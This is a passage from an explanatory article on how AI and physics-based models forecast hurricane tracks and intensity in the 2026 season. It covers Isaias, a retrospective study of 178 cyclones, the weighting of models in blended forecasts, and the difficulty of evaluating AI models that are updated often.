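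KION reports that Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science officer, and a representative of Google DeepMind each cautioned against judging the model by its success with one storm. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that traditional models did better in some other cases.

### Isaias and the 2026 season

In early October 2026, forecasts differed for Isaias, a storm in the Gulf of Mexico. The physics-based models tended to predict a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models tended to predict a stronger, faster one further east. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane.

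The weather technology company HurriLab compared the ensembles' tracks using the fair energy score. This is essentially the average distance between the forecast positions and the true one, minus half the average distance between the forecasts, adjusted for ensemble size. Lower scores are better. An ensemble that puts every forecast 100 kilometres too far west scores 100. A large ensemble with half its forecasts 100 kilometres too far west and half 100 kilometres too far east scores about 50, because its spread reflects some of the uncertainty.

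Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports HurriLab's preliminary results. DeepMind's models were clearly the best, and three days ahead they predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service came next. The two centres' physics-based ensembles came last. They predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

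DeepMind's model was again less successful at forecasting intensity. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that it did worse on Isaias's intensity than the NHC's own blended forecast.

Preliminary figures suggest that Isaias fits the season's pattern. Local 10 reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 per cent better than the NHC's, while its intensity forecasts were only level with the NHC's. HCCA did best on intensity. A second good season matters because the best of several new models in any one year may have been partly lucky.

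However, these figures pool the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026 and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The September figures therefore include no Atlantic hurricanes, and the whole season provides almost no evidence of how the model handles the strongest Atlantic storms.

### A larger test after the event

A retrospective study can cover more storms and examine the forecasts in more detail. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, from October 2026, covers 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength from around the world. For 125 storms in 2021–2023, it compares the IFS ensemble with FourCastNet 3 and a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms in 2025, it uses WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, both fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses. Each 15-day forecast starts 12 hours before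 the first wind report for the storm.

To score location, the team turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a smooth probability map and took the value at the storm's true position. WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble on about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms, and GenCast beat it on 78 per cent. In the earlier years, GenCast beat it on only 68 per cent and FourCastNet 3 on 58 per cent. These percentages exclude storms that appeared in too few forecasts from at least one ensemble, which removed 12 of the 53 storms in 2025. The exclusion probably didn't favour the AI models, since about 79 per cent of WeatherNext 2's forecasts contained the storm, compared with 66 per cent of the IFS ensemble's.

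WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still underestimated peak winds in 2025 at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. Fine-tuning had not removed the problem, and the AI models' storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Forecasts of Storm Amy also placed the storm well but made its winds too weak.

This need not contradict DeepMind's good intensity scores at the NHC, because the two tests measure different things. The study took the strongest wind from the model's global maps. The model the NHC used was also trained directly on storm intensities from the database of observed cyclones, so it could forecast the right maximum wind even if the storm on its global map was too weak.

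The study also tested whether storms with lower pressure had stronger winds, a physical relation. Within each dataset, the team ranked the storms' peak winds and lowest pressures and correlated the ranks. The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for ECMWF's analyses. WeatherNext 2's training score is computed separately for each variable and place, so it didn't directly require wind and pressure to go together. The model must have learned the relation from the data. But halving every wind speed would leave the correlation unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the wind was right for a given pressure.

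The location results also don't settle whether AI or physics-based models are better at forecasting tracks. The paper cites another benchmark, TCBench, in which the US physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles tested. The paper also selected storms already known to have become hurricanes, so it could not count false alarms.

### Two kinds of model side by side

Forecasting centres have added AI models alongside their physics-based ones. ECMWF launched its AI ensemble in July 2025, and the US weather service followed in December. The NHC uses both, along with DeepMind's model, which it added to some of its blended forecasts in 2026.

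A less accurate model can still improve a blend if it makes different mistakes. In an invented example, an AI model's typical error is 100 kilometres, a physics-based model's is 150, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. The best weighted average gives the AI model about three-quarters of the weight and has a typical error of about 90 kilometres. If the correlation were 0.67 or more, adding the physics-based model would bring practically no benefit. Hogsett makes the same point when he calls the two kinds of model complementary.

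When forecasters and AI models disagree, the forecasters usually move part of the way toward the AI forecast. On the morning of 7 October, the NHC shifted its track for Isaias east, but kept it west of both DeepMind's forecast and HCCA's. It also issued coastal watches because some models showed a stronger, faster storm (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). That evening it continued to give more weight to DeepMind and HCCA, and by then it was issuing warnings. The forecasters used the AI forecast to prepare for a dangerous possibility before they fully accepted its track.

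The NHC accepts that this caution makes its forecasts less accurate, because people can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its predicted track shifted from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Comparisons of average error are therefore a little unfair to the NHC.

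Forecasters also have information that the models may not use well. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's operations, told AFP that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to judge a storm's current structure. He also said that specialists decide which models best capture a given storm (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

That decision would be harder for an unprecedented storm, however. HCCA weights each model by its past performance, and forecasters' own trust also depends largely on experience. If an AI model has a high weight because it did well on familiar storms, it will keep that weight in the first storm it can't handle. Disagreement with the physics-based models might then be the only warning, and after Isaias forecasters may be less inclined to heed it.

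### Short records and changing models

The NHC's comparison of models covers a storm's track and peak wind. A good track mostly shows that the model has the broad steering winds right, which is why even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones lost little accuracy on tracks. Accurate peak winds are more informative, but they don't show whether the warm core, the rain or the balance between wind and pressure is right. Checking those would take the full three-dimensional forecasts, archived as they were issued.

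The models also change faster than a record of their forecasts can build up. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones ran during the 2025 hurricane season and that WeatherNext 2, a later update, began operating that October. The ensemble grew from 50 forecasts to 1,000 in 2026, and by September the company was showing an experimental WeatherNext 3. Retraining a network might change how each forecast behaves, even if its average scores are as good as before, whereas running a larger ensemble from the same network needn't.

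Physics-based models change too, and a new version can bring new errors. But the equations of motion normally carry over, so more of the old evidence still applies. Developers can rerun past storms with a retrained AI model, but by then they know the outcomes.

Google DeepMind released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2 in August 2026. Researchers could now run an unchanged copy of each on every new storm, alongside whatever version forecasters are using. After ten seasons, they would have a real-time record for each unchanged model and could see whether later versions had lost any of its abilities.
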